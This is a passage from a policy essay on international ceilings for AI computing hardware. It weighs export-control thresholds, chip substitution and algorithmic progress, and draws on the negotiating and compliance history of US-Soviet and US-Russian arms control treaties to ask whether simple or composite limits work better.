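News reports have disagreed about whether Nvidia plans to sell these chips in China. In March 2026, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*, reported that it was preparing to do so and that the chips were not downgraded. In August, The Information reported that the chips needed no changes because they already complied with US rules. Nvidia called that report incorrect and said it had no such sales and no version for China on its roadmap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*. Whatever Nvidia plans, the definition would bring the substitution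 factor to 1 for chips like the H20 and leave it far higher for chips like these.

### Chips built to fit a threshold

Chip designers have already adapted to limits in US export controls. The October 2022 rules took account of the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800, whose links ran at only 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 officials replaced the link test with one for *performance density*, a chip's TPP divided by its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. They also created a "grey zone" of chips that met the new limit but went against its purpose, and required sellers to notify the government before exporting them. About three weeks later Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China.

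Nvidia fitted each of the three chips closely to the new rules. The H20's links went back up to 900 gigabytes a second, since the main tests no longer counted them. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* noted that Nvidia had adjusted the L20 to the 4,800 TPP threshold. Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as the H100 and cut its speed, which lowered the performance density from 19.4 to 2.9. It then gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's, and no test limited memory speed.

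Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that a December 2024 rule then extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked DRAM that these chips use. A January 2026 rule added a threshold for memory bandwidth alongside the one for TPP. Regulators took more than two years to address the gap with a bandwidth threshold, while Nvidia had taken about three weeks to have samples of a chip that exploited it.

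### Money, power and supply

Nvidia had customers to pay for the H20, but a government under a treaty would have to pay for the substitution itself, at great expense. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so an H20 would have to cost less than about $4,700 for the fleet of 66,892 to be as cheap as the 10,000 H100s. It could hardly cost so little, because it uses the same silicon die as an H100 and more memory. If an H20 cost half as much as an H100, the same budget would buy 20,000 H20s and the factor would be 2.4. A fixed budget would then limit substitution about as much as a power ceiling.

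Substitution also increases power demand. The H20 fleet would draw 27 megawatts instead of 7, a small increase for a large country. But under a ceiling of a million H100-equivalents, the same substitution would raise demand from 700 megawatts to nearly 2,700, about the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. The H20 fleet would also need eight times as much high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make.

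Chips may be the tightest constraint, at least for China. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company was restricting rentals through foreign data centres and that a rack of its B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms can access by any route. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 times by 2030. If it enforces strict controls, the gap reaches 12 times in 2027 and either 17 or 5 times by 2030, depending mainly on how fast China expands its own chip production.

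These are a consultancy's scenarios, and they depend on policies that could change within months. Still, they suggest that an equal ceiling near the current American stock would give China no reason to substitute, because its own stock would be far below the limit. Only the Americans would have a reason to look for chips that the ceiling undercounted. A ceiling low enough to bind both countries would give both a reason to look for them.

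I doubt that cost can replace a second ceiling altogether. Prices fall, factories expand, and a treaty partner can't inspect a rival's budget. A party barred from buying more TPP can also put the money it saves into memory. Putting several warheads on a missile was expensive too, but both superpowers did it when the treaties of the 1970s counted only launchers.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, and no extra hardware measure can fix this weakness in hardware ceilings. MIRI cites a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues for its estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, which means it halves every seven or eight months. MIRI gives no figure for the faster recent trend.

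At threefold a year, better methods would multiply the value of a fixed fleet by 8 in just under two years, which equals the substitution factor for memory bandwidth when H20s replace H100s. In eight months, they would match the factor of 2.1 that a power ceiling leaves open. If the true rate were tenfold a year, the two periods would be about eleven months and four months.

The comparison is rough, because the threefold estimate is about training and the H20's advantage is mostly in answering. MIRI itself says the link between computation and ability is much less certain for further training and for answering than for the initial training run. Answering speed depends on how many bytes a chip reads per token, and software can reduce that number as well. In 16-bit form, the model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 can write at most 24 tokens a second for one user.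 Compressing the model to 38 gigabytes raises the maximum to 88, a 3.7-fold gain that a ceiling on memory bandwidth would not limit, because the hardware is unchanged. Some models also reduce the bytes read by using only part of their weights for each token.

How much this weakens the case for a composite cap depends on the cap's purpose. If the parties mainly want to keep up with each other, published improvements in algorithms help both sides and leave the balance roughly unchanged. Substitution does upset the balance, because the side that buys the lopsided chips first gets ahead, so the extra ceilings remain useful. Secret algorithmic improvements also upset it, and no hardware ceiling would reveal them.

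If the parties want to keep AI below some dangerous level, the extra ceilings achieve less. Cutting the factor from 8 to 1 would gain them just under two years at the threefold rate, and after that a composite cap with fixed numbers would be as outdated as a simple one. A hardware ceiling may slow the improvement somewhat, since some of the advances that Barnett catalogued needed large clusters to test. To offset the rest, the parties would have to restrict research or keep lowering the ceilings, as with a training threshold. At the threefold rate, a ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 1,100 within two years, and a composite cap's limits on power and memory would have to fall with it.

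## Whether simple ceilings are easier to agree

A composite cap on AI hardware is worth having only if rival governments can agree on one. The record of nuclear talks initially seems to suggest that each added limit makes agreement harder.

| Treaty | Length of formal talks | Numerical limits | What held up the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | 6½ years | 4 | Cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber |
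| START I (1991) | 9 years | 7 | Missile defence, then cruise missiles and heavy missiles |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 6 months | 1 | Very little |
| New START (2010) | 1 year | 3 | Inspections, missile-test data and bombers |

Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, says START I took almost twelve years, evidently counting from the signing of SALT II. The table's nine years are counted from June 1982, when the formal talks opened.

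Among the four treaties, the more limits a treaty had, the longer it took to negotiate. If the number of limits and the negotiating time were unrelated, this order would occur by chance one time in 24. But both long negotiations took place during the Cold War and both short ones came after it, so the change in relations between the parties may explain most of the difference. Comparing only treaties from the same period leaves two pairs, and both would be in the expected order by chance one time in four.

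### Where the time went

Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat whom Nazarkin quotes, recalled that the two sides spent the first year and a half of the SALT talks unable to agree on what to limit. The Americans mainly wanted to restrict missile defences, where the Soviet Union was making progress, while the Soviets wanted to restrict offensive weapons, where the Americans were far ahead. They compromised in May 1971, a year before the first agreements.

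At a two-day meeting in Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the main limits for SALT II. Each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which no more than 1,320 could carry several warheads. The two governments needed another four and a half years to finish the treaty. Much of the argument was about how to treat cruise missiles and whether the Soviet Backfire bomber had enough range to count. Even with a single ceiling on delivery vehicles, negotiators would have had to decide whether to count the Backfire.

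A dispute about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty delayed START I even longer. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences that included weapons in space. Soviet leaders thought this shield would encourage an American first strike. They refused to cut their missiles unless both sides promised to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, demanding 15 to 20 years at first and later ten. The Americans would accept no more than seven. The two sides also disagreed about what testing the treaty allowed and what should happen when the promise expired. A joint statement at the 1987 Washington summit left these disagreements unresolved, using wording that each side read in its own way. Nazarkin calls it a "lip-stick compromise".

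In February 1986 Nazarkin had suggested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that the Soviet Union drop its demand for a binding promise and instead declare that it would leave START if the Americans violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Shevardnadze said nothing at the time, but he made the change at a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989. The delegations then finished START I in 22 months. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START.

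### The last 22 months of START I

The two main ceilings dated from the Reykjavik summit of 1986. Four of the disputes that remained after the Wyoming meeting show how much of the negotiating was about the extra limits.

The Soviets wanted to count air-launched cruise missiles that could fly more than 600 kilometres, which was the figure in SALT II and the farthest their interceptor aircraft could cover. The Americans proposed 1,500, then 1,000, then 800, because they were testing a missile with a range of 800. Secretary of State James Baker accepted 600 in Moscow in May 1990, hours before his flight home. He did so after promising that the new missile, which the United States later cancelled, would never carry a nuclear warhead.

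The Americans wanted all the cruise missiles on one bomber to count as a single warhead. Soviet bombers had no bases near the United States, and each extra missile cut their range by about 700 kilometres, so the Soviets would have gained less from that rule. The negotiators eventually counted ten warheads for an American bomber and eight for a Soviet one.

In October 1990 the Soviets asked for the right to build new silos for their SS-18 heavy missiles to replace silos they destroyed. The chief American negotiator, Richard Burt, would not agree without a reason, and Nazarkin hinted that Moscow was worried about Kazakhstan, which had 104 of the missiles and a strong anti-nuclear movement. Days later the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked his Soviet counterpart about the silos and was told there were no such plans. Cheney then spread the claim that the Russians had deceived Baker.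 The dispute calmed down only after two Soviet ministers sent a formal letter.

The Soviets were developing a mobile missile that the Americans wanted to treat as an existing type, so the two sides argued over how much a missile had to change to count as a new type. The heads of the two armed forces settled this and the other remaining military questions in July 1991.

The cruise-missile disputes would have arisen even under a warhead ceiling alone, since any such ceiling needs a rule for bombers. The silo dispute came directly from a sublimit, and the dispute over new types came from the controls on modernisation. The extra limits therefore lengthened the START I negotiations, but they do not account for all nine years.

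By then, relations between the two countries had improved enough to help the talks, but domestic politics slowed them. Five Soviet institutions had to approve the instructions for Nazarkin's delegation. Oleg Baklanov, a senior Communist Party official, wanted to stop the talks altogether and cited an American newspaper article that presented the draft as a Soviet surrender. The White House repeatedly rejected deals that Burt had provisionally made. A shorter treaty would have faced some of the same opposition, because Baklanov objected to the reductions themselves.

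### Two quick treaties

President George W. Bush announced in November 2001 that the United States would cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The Moscow Treaty, which he and President Putin signed the following May, used the same range and had no sublimits. According to Semenov, the treaty essentially made legally binding what each president had already said he would do.

The negotiators saved most of the work by not defining what they were limiting. The Americans counted only "operationally deployed" warheads, so they could comply by taking warheads off missiles and storing them. Russia understood the limit differently. The treaty also had no inspections of its own. Six months is therefore a fair estimate of how long it takes to write down a number that both sides already intend to reach, but it is little help in estimating how long rivals who want different things would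 need to agree.

The next attempt at a light agreement failed, and the United States and Russia later agreed on a longer treaty instead. In 2006 Bush and Putin agreed to discuss what should follow START I, which would expire in 2009. The United States offered little more than a slightly fuller Moscow Treaty, with verification reduced to confidence-building measures. Russia considered the American draft of October 2008 extremely weak, and the talks ended without an agreement. Under President Obama, the two countries negotiated New START, which has three ceilings and a long Protocol, between April 2009 and April 2010.

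The warhead ceiling is not among the main obstacles in Semenov's account, which relies partly on leaked American cables from the talks. The Americans wanted to keep START I's permanent monitors outside a Russian missile factory and its unlimited exchange of data from test flights. The Russians saw no use for either in checking the new limits, and they worried that the data would help American missile defence. The Americans also proposed counting the weapons actually available for each bomber, which would have meant inspecting storage sites. Russia refused because of the cost and technical difficulty. The final provision on flight data owed a lot to the US Senate, which wanted it to build confidence.

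Both governments also had reasons to hurry, since START I's inspections were about to end and they wanted to show progress before a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2010. They could start from START I's definitions, whereas a first AI agreement would have no earlier definitions to build on. The one year New START took to negotiate is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI agreement might take. START I is a better guide, if its years of deadlock over missile defence are excluded.

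### Troitskiy's study of treaty numbers

Troitskiy (2019), in *Focal Points in Arms Control*, examined how much conspicuous solutions have helped arms negotiators to agree. His study appears in *Focal Points in Negotiation*, edited by Schuessler and van der Rijt (2019). He divides the outcomes of arms talks into three types:

- **Outcomes without a focal point.** The parties choose a number that suits them both, and its roundness or prominence doesn't have to draw either away from its preferred position. He says most treaty numbers are like this, including New START's 1,550 and the dozens of limits in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which covered tanks, artillery and aircraft.
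- **Non-equilibrium focal points.** The parties settle on a conspicuous solution while another one remains available. For example, they may choose equal totals although one side could still argue for equal cuts. Such a settlement can shift suddenly.
- **Equilibrium focal points.** The solution stands out and has no obvious competitor based on a different idea of fairness.

He gives few clear examples of equilibrium focal points. He says zero is the most attractive number in arms control, but that other numbers compete with it. A ban on nuclear weapons would treat every state alike, but a state that secretly kept a few would gain a great advantage, so allowing a small number might be safer.

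Troitskiy found that negotiators argue mainly about principles, and that the numbers follow fairly easily once they agree on one. In the talks on forces in Europe, the Soviet Union had more troops and tanks and wanted both alliances to cut by the same proportion. NATO wanted both to end up with the same totals, which meant larger Soviet cuts. The two sides had argued over this since the early 1970s. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted equal totals in 1988, and the treaty, with its dozens of limits, was ready by November 1990. This is some evidence against the idea that more limits mean longer talks, although the Cold War was ending at the same time.

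The dispute over missile defence in START I also fits his argument, because no choice of ceilings could have reconciled the two sides' principles. One side appealed to stability, which it thought required both countries to remain vulnerable to retaliation, and the other to a government's duty to protect its own people.

Troitskiy says that the terms for monitoring a treaty often cause more argument than its numbers, and Semenov's account of New START agrees. There is less evidence that the numbers were easy to agree. Troitskiy cites one magazine column from 2012 for the claim that neither side found the limit of 1,550 warheads a major concession. The narrow range that the presidents set for warheads in 2009 supports him. But their range for delivery vehicles was wide, and Semenov describes the extra ceiling on launchers as a major achievement of the Russian delegation, which suggests that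 the Americans did not want it at first.

Troitskiy also claims that treaties based on an agreed principle tend to be more stable. He argues from examples and doesn't count how many treaties of each kind survived. Part of the claim follows from his definitions, since he calls an outcome an equilibrium when nobody has a good alternative to propose.

### Three inspections or seven

A simple number can also block an agreement. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering up to three inspections a year on their territory and the Americans were asking for seven.

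Five inspections a year was an obvious compromise between the Soviet offer of three and the American demand for seven, but the governments didn't take it. They also hadn't agreed how many inspectors would come, how long they would stay or how much ground they could cover, so three thorough inspections might have revealed more than seven brief ones. The public could follow the gap between three and seven much more easily than those details. The gap reflected a disagreement of principle, since the Soviets suspected that inspections were a cover for spying and the Americans thought that a ban without enough of them would invite cheating. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

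When negotiators returned to a complete ban in the 1990s, they faced and solved a similar dispute over who could order an inspection. According to Melamud and Schuessler, Western governments wanted an inspection to go ahead unless a council of member states voted to stop it. Other governments feared American spying and wanted it to go ahead only if enough members voted in favour. The Western side gave way on the principle, and the argument turned to how many of the 51 votes an inspection should need.

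The United States proposed requiring 17 votes, while Russia, China, India and Pakistan proposed 38. The second group came down to 34, and the chairman proposed a simple majority, 26. Nearly everyone accepted, but China offered 30, halfway between 26 and 34. With the deadline close, the others agreed to 30.

Splitting the difference worked in 1996 because the negotiators had already settled what a vote did, who sat on the council and how inspections would run. Much of that was still open in 1963. The 1996 treaty also shows that a simple limit can take a long time to agree. Zero tests is about as simple as a limit can be, but the treaty opened for signature 42 years after the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to testing.

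### What counts as equal

As soon as anyone proposed a number for an AI agreement, countries would have to decide between equal cuts and equal totals. They would face the same question again with each extra hardware measure, because they use chips of different designs. The next table compares two hypothetical countries. Country A owns 400,000 Nvidia B200s, and Country B owns 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs.

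| | Country A | Country B | A's holding as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 400,000 | 300,000 | 1.3 |
| Total TPP | 14.4 billion | 3.6 billion | 4.0 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.2 million | 0.96 million | 3.3 |

If both countries halve their fleets, Country A keeps its lead on every measure. If they accept equal ceilings at Country B's present level, Country A must give up 25% of its chips under a limit on chip numbers, 70% under a limit on memory bandwidth and 75% under a limit on TPP. So even if negotiators agreed on equal ceilings, they would still disagree about which measure to limit.

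Suppose they choose TPP. Country A keeps 100,000 chips and matches Country B's computing speed, but Country B now has 20% more memory bandwidth. Country A could ask for a second ceiling, on memory bandwidth, set at its own total of 800,000 terabytes a second. Country B would then have to retire 50,000 chips, leaving it with a sixth less TPP than Country A. A shared ceiling of 960,000 would let Country B keep its whole fleet, but Country A would have to buy chips with more memory bandwidth to use its full allowance. The countries could have the same dispute over power, where the one with less efficient chips would be at a disadvantage.

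A single ceiling avoids most of these arguments, but only by leaving the other differences uncounted. The parties must also choose a measure, which can take a long time. Brown and Zartman cite the North American Free Trade Agreement talks, where negotiators had to define how much of a car must come from the region. Eleven months in, the three governments were still looking for a way to measure this. In May 1992 they agreed to use net cost, and could then argue about the percentage. Canada would not go above 60%, the United States wanted 65%, and they settled on 62.5%.

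### What several measures let negotiators trade

When two countries bargain over one number, moving towards one country's preferred level means moving away from the other's. With several numbers, each can give way on what matters less to it. Nazarkin describes such a trade in START I, in which Baker gave up 200 kilometres of cruise-missile range in return for permission to keep a conventional missile.

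The long dispute over how far a country's waters extend is a larger example. Brown and Zartman describe how governments tried to settle a width at conferences in 1930, 1958 and 1960. At the 1960 conference, a proposal for six miles of territorial sea and six more of exclusive fishing failed by one vote. Naval powers wanted narrow limits so their ships could move freely, while many coastal states wanted wide ones for security or fishing. Governments finally agreed on a convention in 1982, after a nine-year conference, by treating these interests separately instead of settling on a single width. The convention allowed 12 miles of territorial sea, kept important straits open to ships and gave coastal states economic rights out to 200 miles.

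Negotiators could make a similar trade over chips. Suppose one country cares most about training new models and the other about serving existing ones to a large population. The first might accept a lower ceiling on memory bandwidth in exchange for a higher one on TPP, and the second might accept the reverse. Each government could tell its legislators that it had won on the measure that mattered. If the agreement capped only TPP, the two countries could bargain only over who got more of it.

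Trading concessions across several measures works only if the countries have different priorities and are willing to reveal them. Two governments that both want to lead in training would gain little from adding a second measure. Packages also let one dispute hold up everything else, as missile defence did in the START I negotiations. An AI agreement that tied chip ceilings to export controls would give each side more to trade but also more reasons to stop negotiating.

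### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China had begun talks on AI by late 2026, but their public statements mention no ceiling on hardware. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents (both announcements are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and China called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

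Describing the agenda on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments can cooperate on both subjects without counting anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's summary of the meeting mentioned AI chips (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

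The leaders did agree on a principle. Bessent said the next day that they wanted no major military operation to begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the kind of all-or-nothing limit that Schelling thought easiest to settle on. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not publicly explained how they would monitor it, and that they still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. As with the Moscow Treaty, they agreed quickly and left the definitions for later.

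The existing hardware limits are American, and Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry said the new restrictions broke understandings between the two leaders. On 24 November it nevertheless extended a pause in its own export restrictions on gallium and other minerals used in chips, as The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reported. The article cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would have come from rented data centres abroad. Negotiators of a hardware ceiling would have to decide whether to count rented chips towards the total of the country that hosts them or the one that uses them.

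Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. If they are right about China, it would reject a freeze at present levels and hold out for an equal ceiling. But in Rhodium Group's scenarios the United States has at least seven times China's computing power in 2027, so a ceiling at China's level that year would require the United States to give up at least six-sevenths of its own.

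## Whether simple ceilings cause fewer disputes and last longer

A treaty with fewer limits should in principle give governments less to dispute. Two treaties besides START I and New START help to test this. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set sublimits for each region as well as overall limits.

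| Treaty | Numerical limits | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1, set at zero | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew |
| New START | 3 | 2011–2026 | It expired |
| START I | 7 | 1994–2009 | It expired |
| CFE | Dozens | 1992–2023 (for Russia) | Russia suspended it in 2007 and withdrew in 2023 |

The INF Treaty, the simplest of the four, and the CFE Treaty, the most complicated, each formally lasted 31 years, while START I and New START each lasted 15. The difference is explained by the treaties' end dates, not by their number of limits. START I had a 15-year term and New START had a ten-year term with one possible five-year extension, while the INF and CFE treaties had no end date.

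### START I: how to check the numbers

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) reports that by December 2001 the Soviet Union's successor states held 4,894 warheads on ballistic missiles, six below the sublimit, and 150 heavy missiles, four below. The United States accepted these totals despite the small margins, and its complaints were about the verification rules.

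When inspectors came to count the warheads on a missile, the host could put covers over the warheads to hide their design. Some Russian covers were so large that the Americans couldn't be sure how many warheads were underneath. The American Trident II had raised a similar concern, and in February 2005, at their Kings Bay submarine base, the Americans demonstrated a device for checking how its cover was fitted, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. A year later Russia held its own demonstration for the SS-25, a mobile missile, as the department's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) records.

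Several other disputes concerned mobile missiles. Russia had to notify the Americans within five days when a new launcher first left its factory, but it moved some to a "break-in" area more than 60 miles away without notifying them. It kept some SS-25 launchers outside their declared areas while it was building those areas. It also stopped inspectors from measuring some mobile missile canisters to confirm the type of missile. The Americans also said Russia had failed to hand over all the required data from some test flights.

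Only the dispute about covers would clearly have arisen under a single ceiling on warheads. The rules on launchers and canisters supported the separate limits on mobile missiles, and much of the test data served the throw-weight limit and the counting rule for new types. The Arms Control Association (2010) likewise traced START I's elaborate verification measures to its layered limits. The additional limits led to more disputes because they required more inspection rules.

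Russia had complaints too, two of which Collina and Crail describe in *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. The United States had converted five missile silos in California to hold missile interceptors, which Russia said the treaty did not allow. It had also converted B-1 bombers to carry conventional weapons without, in Russia's view, proving that the change was irreversible.

The two governments settled most of these disputes. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for compliance, said in 2010 that the rest were minor and "went away when START went out of force". She also said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. That is hard to reconcile with her department's 2005 report, which found that Russia "continues to violate" the rules on new mobile launchers.

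### New START: converted launchers, then no inspections

New START's longest technical dispute arose from the rule that launchers and bombers stopped counting toward the treaty's limits once they were converted. The United States disabled 56 missile tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, and converted 41 B-52H bombers. In February 2018 it declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the limit.

Russia said it couldn't confirm that the changes were irreversible. If the 97 converted items still counted, the American total was 897, which was 12% over the ceiling. Because the Americans had left no margin, the dispute over what "converted" meant was also a dispute over whether they had broken the treaty.

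The two sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that its inspectors did not have equal access to American sites. It then called off a November meeting of the treaty's consultative commission in Egypt, and later refused to reschedule it because of American statements and actions over the war in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He argued that the earlier treaties belonged to a "climate of trust" that no longer existed, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

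The loss of access soon led to a dispute about numbers. American officials said they could not determine whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads throughout 2022, because it was close to the limit and they could no longer do spot checks (The Washington Times, 2023). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a suspicion that Russia exceeded the limit by a small number for part of 2024. By then, the U.S. State Department (2025) complained, Russia had also stopped notifying the Americans of which weapons it had converted or eliminated.

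New START still ran to its final day. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, without inspections. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. Six days after the treaty lapsed, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

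The three numerical limits were easy to offer again without a treaty, while the inspections and the commission stopped. This is some of the best evidence for simple ceilings, but weaker evidence that the limits still restrain either side, since neither can check the other's warheads and either can change its mind.

American objections to New START were about the weapons and countries it left out, not its complexity. Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, complained that it didn't cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. He also said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" in 2026, according to RFE/RL. China has refused to join talks on reductions. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three countries' leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen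 on 19 November 2026, but set no date and announced no arms control talks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters he saw no grounds for formal talks, with the Americans alone or with China as well, according to Коммерсантъ. He added that security talks would have to cover more than nuclear weapons.

### The INF Treaty: one missile and 500 kilometres

The INF Treaty caused little trouble between Washington and Moscow for most of the time it was in force. The two governments destroyed about 2,600 missiles in three years, and in 2005 the State Department had no complaint about Russia's compliance. Inspections had ended in May 2001, as the treaty specified.

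In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty let either side test a missile of any range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American officials said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. They argued that the tests together showed a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres.

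Because the limit was zero, the treaty depended on whether one missile's range was above or below 500 kilometres. Inspectors no longer had the right to examine the missile, and they could hardly have determined its range by looking at a parked launcher. The treaty's commission discussed the missile in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The dispute over range was probably not the only reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned class.

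The ban's upper range limit had also raised a question when, in 2012 and 2013, Russia test-flew a missile over a distance that the ban covered. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the 2013 Arms Control Compliance Report* inferred from an American intelligence report that the missile could fly more than 5,500 kilometres, which put it outside the ban.

### Conventional forces: where Russia could keep its tanks

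The CFE Treaty had the most limits and the longest list of complaints. Its regional sublimits were meant to stop either alliance from massing forces for an attack. They also restricted how much equipment Russia could keep on its own northern and southern "flanks". When Russia went to war in Chechnya, on the southern flank, it wanted more forces there than the treaty allowed, and it missed the 1995 deadline for meeting the limits. The next year, the members agreed to shrink the flank zone and give Russia until 1999 to comply. By July 2002, Russia's declared forces were within the looser limits that members had negotiated in the 1999 adapted version of the treaty.

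Western governments would not ratify the 1999 adapted version of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia objected to the delay, to the flank limits that still applied to it, and to American plans in eastern Europe. In 2007 it suspended its participation in the original treaty.

The State Department's 2005 report also lists many smaller disputes. Russia stopped declaring some vehicles that looked like armoured personnel carriers and said it had included them by mistake in 1992. Belarus had nearly 150 tanks "awaiting export", which didn't count towards its limit. Armenia was more than 30 over its limit for one class of fighting vehicle until it transferred nearly 60 to its internal security forces. Azerbaijan stopped reporting some units and said this was because Armenian forces occupied their garrisons.

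### Sorting the disputes

| Treaty | Over a number | Over a definition | Over access or politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | None | The range of one cruise missile | China's absence |
| New START | Small excesses that the Americans suspected in 2022 and 2024 | When a converted launcher or bomber stops counting | Inspections, the war in Ukraine |
| START I | None | When a new launcher starts counting, and when a converted one stops | Warhead covers, canisters, test data |
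| CFE | Russia's flanks, Armenia's vehicles | Look-alike vehicles, tanks for export | Troops in Georgia and Moldova, closed sites |

Disputes became more common as the limits multiplied. This comparison favors short treaties, however, because governments can only record a breach of a rule that exists. The parties still disagreed under the Moscow Treaty, though its single undefined limit gave them little to accuse each other of. Russia had hoped to settle matters in two bodies created alongside the treaty, but the working groups on openness stopped meeting after January 2005, according to the Arms Control Association's *ReSTART*.

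The number of disputes was a poor predictor of how a treaty ended. START I had far more disputes than the INF Treaty, but it expired with Russia within every main limit. The INF Treaty ended over its one serious dispute.

No government left any of the four agreements simply because it was complex. START I is the closest case, since its parties could have extended it but chose to replace it with a lighter agreement. The CFE Treaty's flank limits, a set of sublimits, did help drive Russia out. But Russia objected to being restricted in where it could station troops inside its own borders, and a single rule with that effect would probably have annoyed it as much. The case is a warning against sublimits that fall on one party when the others have stopped offering anything in return.

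Much of the breakdown in US-Russian arms control was also political. In *Negotiating with Putin's Russia*, Albertson (2021) blames the lack of progress after 2010 mainly on Putin's mistrust and accumulated grievances, and thinks no agreement format, however clever, would have overcome them. He worked on New START for the American government, so he gives the American side's account, but Russia also gave political reasons for suspending the treaty.

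### Commissions and small breaches

Each of the four treaties had a standing commission where the parties could argue about compliance without threatening to leave. Routine disputes that technicians could settle rarely reached presidents. START I's commission was the busiest. The U.S. Department of Defense lists its agreements numbered up to 55, or roughly three or four a year. Most deal with routine matters, such as new types of inspection aircraft, the waters within five kilometres of submarine bases, the settling of accounts and the replacement of radiation detectors. One changed the size criteria in connection with a new Russian missile.

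A treaty's commission could settle disputes only while both sides wanted the treaty. New START's commission stopped meeting when relations broke down over Ukraine, and the INF Treaty's commission could not settle a dispute in which each side regarded its own account of a missile as fact.

The evidence on small breaches favours ceilings above zero. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American officials judged that any excess Russia may have had over 1,550 warheads during 2022 was not militarily significant. Under a limit of zero, a single missile is a violation, and nobody can dismiss it that way. A ban is the strongest focal point by Schelling's test, but it also makes even minor cheating look like the end of the agreement.

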